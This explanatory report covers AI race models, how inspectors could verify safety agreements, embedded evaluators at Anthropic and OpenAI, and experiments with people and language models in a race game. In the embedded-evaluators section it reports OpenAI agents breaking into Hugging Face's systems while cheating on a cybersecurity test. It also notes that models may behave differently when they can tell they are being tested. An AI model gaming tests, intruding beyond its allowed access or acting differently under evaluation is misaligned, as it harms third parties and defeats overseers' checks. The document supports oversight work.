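An inspector could check a safety promise without publishing anyone's capability. In the two-developer example from the first section, where neither knows anyone's capability, both would double their payoffs if they both chose complete safety, but either could then gain by cutting corners. Suppose an inspector could see both safety levels and report any cut in time for the other developer to cut its own. Breaking the promise would then lead back to the lower payoff, so neither developer would gain by it.

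A promise to go slowly is harder to verify without revealing capability, because capability is what the promise limits. The inspector could report only whether each developer was below an agreed limit, so a rival wouldn't learn whether the other developer was a week or a year from reaching it.

Firms that follow the pacing strategy eventually end up level with each other, and each knows it. In the 2013 model with public information, a leader with no margin over the runner-up takes no precautions. If both models are roughly right, a pacing agreement makes racing less likely while it lasts but more dangerous if it collapses. This is another reason to catch cheating early, while the parties can still repair the agreement.

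### How long cheating can stay hidden

An invented example shows why delay matters. Suppose cheating brings a developer an extra g a month until its rivals find out after L months. (Here g is a sum of money, not the speed of safety research.) Cooperation, which is worth v a month to the developer, then ends for good. If the developer values a payoff next month at d times the same payoff now, cheating gains it g(1 − d<sup>L</sup>)/(1 − d) and costs it vd<sup>L</sup>/(1 − d). The agreement therefore holds if

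g/v ≤ d<sup>L</sup>/(1 − d<sup>L</sup>).

The table sets d at 0.95. Its last column adds a 2 percent chance each month that a false alarm ends the agreement, which has the same effect as lowering d to 0.931.

| Months until rivals find out | Largest g/v at which the agreement holds | The same with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
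| 24 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If rivals detect cheating within three months, the agreement holds even when cheating is worth six times as much as cooperating, but if they take a year, it holds only when cheating is worth at most slightly more. False alarms lower both limits, so an inspector gains little by reporting faster if that causes many more of them.

A monthly discount factor of 0.95 is about right for a race that has a 5 percent chance of ending each month, but it would be low if it reflected only impatience for money. The laboratories in Gan's model discount future payoffs by only 0.25 percent a month. At that rate, an agreement with a one-year delay would hold even if the temptation to break it were 33 times the value of cooperation.

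*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes an extension in which firms learn of each other's new models only at deployment, a fixed time after development. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race undetected for that long. Its rival then starts racing too, but because both firms are now at full speed, the first firm keeps its lead, and the extra profit from it, until a disaster occurs.

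The longest lag at which the agreement holds depends on the hazard. When the hazard is low, the firms prefer racing, and no agreement to pace lasts even with a short lag. When it is high enough, pacing holds whatever the lag. At hazards in between, pacing holds only if the lag is below a limit, which the paper's formulas give for the example in the previous section. If going beyond the safety level brings a constant hazard of 0.6, the lag must be below 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9 the limit is 0.61, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Racing for one unit of time would multiply a firm's profits about sevenfold if its rival stood still, so these lags are long enough for large changes.

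An agreement can hold with slower inspection when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats also risks its own future profits. Faster disclosure can make pacing possible, but it doesn't ensure that the firms choose it, because racing by both firms remains a Nash equilibrium in the extension however short the lag.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper from July, studies two firms that cannot slow down and cannot restart once they stop. The danger lasts as long as either is still developing. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival were not developing. A firm that reaches this point can stop safely because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

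If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, it has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first. When news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster news, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium. Under some further conditions on profits and hazard, the firms' overshoot also shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

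In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing forever stops being an equilibrium once firms learn that a rival has stopped after an average delay of less than 15 units of time. If a unit is a year, firms in the example discount the future at 10 percent a year and a race brings a disaster about once a year. A delay below 15 years therefore rules out an endless race, but a disaster may still happen before the race ends. If one firm stops immediately and the other continues until it finds out, the probability of a disaster in the meantime, at the example's disaster rate, is 94 percent when the average delay is 15 years, 50 percent when it is one year, and 8 percent when it is a month.

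Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can also do harm when trust is very low. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the type that never stops racing. The two can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster information makes it safer to stop first, but it also gives each firm more reason to ignore the agreed date and keep racing until it sees the rival stop, because it now loses less by waiting.

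In the example, suppose a firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firm can keep to an agreed date if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 years, both firms race until disaster. If news is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, slower news can help in this way only when the firm puts the chance between about 7 and 12 percent, so this is a weak argument for keeping inspections slow.

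### What inspectors could check

Governments would need ways to check that others are keeping an agreement without taking their word for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on three tasks: finding the computers used for AI, checking that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that the results of safety evaluations are genuine. The report uses limits on training as a substitute for an approach it describes as closer to ideal, in which an international body approves a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It describes that approach as too hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood.

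Finding large data centres is probably the easiest part, because they use so much electricity. Finding chips that a state has bought secretly or spread over many small sites is harder. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what they are being used for.

One way to do this is compute accounting. The operator declares what work its chips have done, and inspectors check whether the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done in that time. They can also repeat a sample of it to see whether they get the same results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of verification, discusses several weak points:

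- A chip may contain a hidden backdoor, which could allow it to report false information.
- An AI model can give slightly different outputs when it runs twice on the same input, so an honest operator's results may not match the inspector's.
- Operators sometimes duplicate operations, which makes it harder to tell whether the declared work accounts for all the chips.

Small errors in the accounts can leave room for a lot of cheating. Suppose inspectors can account for 90 percent of a data centre's capacity. A training run that would take the whole centre one month could then run in the remaining 10 percent for ten months. More accurate accounts would make the run take longer, giving inspectors more time to find it by other methods, but would not necessarily reveal it sooner.

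These methods are proposals, and neither of the two 2025 reports describes a complete system in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is not very clear how to combine methods so that they cover one another's weaknesses instead of adding new ones.

Safety effort is harder to measure than computing power. Inspectors could confirm that a developer ran an evaluation on the model it named and did not alter the result. But the result can still mislead, because models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Counting the money spent or computing power used on safety would help little, since safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research.

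Inspectors might also have to monitor developers other than the leader, because checking the leader alone would miss much of the danger when the losers' systems can cause a disaster too. Emery and colleagues find that developers take fewer precautions in such a race, partly because each relies on the others' care.

Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest to see from outside. Employees know about these models, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them. Outside evaluators could also work alongside a company's employees. The two companies that had promised this had begun trying it by November 2026.

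### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

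The incident also exposes a weak assumption in the extension to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which is that a model brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. If internal models can already cause harm, hiding them conceals an existing danger as well as delaying a rival's response.

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh mention such evaluators in their September paper as a way to shorten or remove the lag between developing a model and revealing it.

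On 15 October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

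METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the scheme with banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The scheme is weaker than banking supervision because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is there by Anthropic's agreement.

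Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator also raises doubts about independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself says that evaluators need financial independence, among other things.

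OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements. It named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
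| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Review the tests that OpenAI uses to check models' alignment after training |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on its work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to hide data just because it is unflattering.

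Critics say this is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access.

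Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them what documents leave out, and a dispute in October may make employees less willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

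The pilots also leave gaps because they are short. Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A developer that knew when its assessors would leave could wait until then to break a promise. If nobody returned for a year, the delay in the invented example would be twelve months, and the agreement would hold only if the temptation to break it were at most 1.2 times the value of cooperation.

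Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Neither the pilots nor the White House Accord gives evaluators a limit on development speed to enforce. The companies say the work concerns model safety and the quality of safeguards, and Anthropic regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Rivals may therefore learn a lot about each other's precautions without learning whether either is speeding up.

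METR, unusually, has agreements with both companies. If competition law and METR's contracts allowed, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace without sharing either one's figures. The companies would first have to agree on a pace and let METR stay long enough to check that they were keeping to it.

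## Do people behave as the race models assume?

A report that a rival is keeping an agreement helps only if developers respond to it. In the race models, developers respond because each one either picks whatever serves it best or copies whoever is earning more. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, although experimental races are much smaller than the real one.

### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a participant forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever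 was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and participants who tied split the prize.

A participant who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but the loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

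| Participant's choices | Rival's choices | Average points at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two reckless participants do slightly better than two careful ones. When it is 60 or 90 percent, they do much worse, but a participant who makes a single unsafe choice against a careful rival still wins the whole prize, at a risk of only 7 or 10 percent respectively.

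The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 participants, in 172 pairs, made from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but the data did not support this. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate set of gambles did not predict their choices.

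The drop from 64 to 56 percent is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Raising the maximum risk is the closest this experiment comes to testing a remedy, since a penalty would also make unsafe conduct worse for whoever chose it. The experiment found no difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. This is discouraging for penalties, but the change was small. In a nine-round race, it raises the risk from each unsafe choice only from 7 to 10 percentage points.

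One race model predicts these choices poorly. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, players imitate whichever strategy earns more. There are four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in their first move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the model and reports that, with strong imitation, it predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. People chose safely much more often than predicted at the two lower levels and much less often at the highest.

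The model fits best when imitation is weak and players often try strategies at random. A player then has a 62 percent chance of switching to a strategy that earns 50 points more, instead of being almost certain to switch. Payoffs still matter, but they don't produce the sharp thresholds that appear in many race models. A remedy that looks decisive in a model because it moves developers across a threshold might therefore affect people more gradually.

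### Answering a rival in kind

Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression by Fernández Domingos and Han, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a probability from 45 to 66 percent.

They looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment. It is also weaker in their preplanned analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe choices. In that analysis, when a participant's own last choice was Safe, a rival's unsafe choice multiplies the participant's odds of choosing unsafe by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

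If developers do reciprocate, an agreement is more likely to hold when each can see that the others are keeping it. Katzke and Futerman point out that verification leaves the payoffs of a race unchanged, so a developer that would cheat on an honest rival will still do so. Verification helps developers that prefer to be safe as long as their rivals are, and the experiment suggests that many people have this preference.

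But more than half of all choices were still unsafe, even though participants saw their rival's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk after every round. They could not talk, make promises or agree on penalties. Transparency also had no downside for them, whereas Katzke and Futerman warn that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that reveal its military secrets.

The participants' response was also much milder than a grim trigger. A mild response deters cheating less, but it makes an agreement more likely to survive a false alarm.

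### Taking risks when behind

The evidence that people take more risks when they are behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, someone one step behind had about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe than someone who was level. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. But after a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

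In a reanalysis, Pham and colleagues also found that the rival's last choice predicts what people do next better than the gap between the players does. The rival's choice carried 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap 14 percent. But the predictions scored only 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

The rules of the experiment gave trailing participants a good reason to take risks. Only a winner or a tied participant could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe in every round and earn 1.4 extra points each time without danger. Similarly, in the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a market where a trailing developer's own system could ruin it, being behind might not encourage risk in the same way.

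If the finding holds up, promises like OpenAI's may be hard to keep, because they ask a trailing developer to stop just when it is most tempted to hurry. But the experiment didn't test such a promise, and participants who fell behind gained nothing from the leader's success or safety, unlike the runner-up in the three-developer example. The finding is better read as a reason to back the promise with something that makes stopping attractive or returning to the race difficult.

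A shared prize could also discourage a trailing developer from taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments on contests in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win, or when more of the reward went to the winner. Those contests did not involve AI, but they support the idea that reducing the gap in reward between first and second place would make developers more careful.

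### Private setbacks and small stakes

In the experiment, a participant who took risks could lose only their own earnings, whereas in most race models, including Gan's, an accident ruins everyone. Because the participants bore all the losses from their own risk-taking, they had more reason to limit it than developers in those models do, but they still chose Unsafe most of the time.

It is hard to predict how people would respond if an accident harmed both racers. They might be more careful because they could hurt someone else, or they might race harder because being careful would no longer protect them. Answering a rival's unsafe choice with another would also have a different effect, because it would add to a danger both already faced.

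The stakes were also small. In a race of average length, a participant could lose at most about £2.50, and still kept a fixed payment of £2 for taking part. People may take risks with £2.50 that they would not take with a company or other people's lives. But the rewards for winning the real race are also far larger, so the small stakes don't necessarily make participants look more reckless than developers are.

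Managers, investors, lawyers and safety staff also influence decisions at an AI company. They could restrain an executive who wanted to retaliate against a rival, or push a cautious one to keep up. An experiment on individuals whose average age was 28 can't show which is more likely.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same two-player game. Two were small OpenAI models, three were from Google's Gemini Flash line, and two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, the models chose the unsafe option between 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time.

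The next table compares people with the five models for which Pham and colleagues report separate rates at each risk level. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
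| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models and Claude Opus 5 responded to the level of risk more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest.

People also varied more than the models did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races fell into all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two. This is partly a result of the method, because copies of one model with the same instructions are much more alike than hundreds of different people. A model that matches the human average may therefore still be a poor stand-in for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, but its rival's last choice did little to predict what it did.

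A sentence describing the company's executive could change the models' behaviour far more than the risk level changed people's behaviour. Replacing the most cautious description with the most daring one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If developers ever let AI agents make such decisions, the wording of their instructions could matter as much as the incentives that the remedies try to change.

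Only OpenAI's two small models played races with more competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results neither support nor undermine a cap on the number of developers, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and each model played only ten races at each combination of group size and risk level.

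It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models may have done better, but we can't tell from their choices alone whether they were weighing risks or reacting to words like "safe".

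### Role-playing the race

Simulation games give players a richer scenario instead of small payments. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they get closer to building an AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

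No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the person running the game explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the risks of AI, and company teams often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. When all research was public, companies almost always raced, so publication alone may not end the contest as it does in Gan's model.

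In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Katzke and Futerman see the same danger in a race between states.

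The games are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions, and co-wrote the paper. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Players also knew the game would end within hours, so a team that broke an agreement lost little future cooperation.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that games often went better when players paused before reaching the most advanced AI. This could partly reflect the facilitators' own views about safety, since they judged how safe each system was, often with the help of dice. But the finding fits with the fact that every team refused to wait at the last moment. Agreements made in the closing stage usually failed to satisfy both states, and the best chances of success came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and including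 strict verification. It would therefore be better to settle the details of a clause like OpenAI's well in advance.
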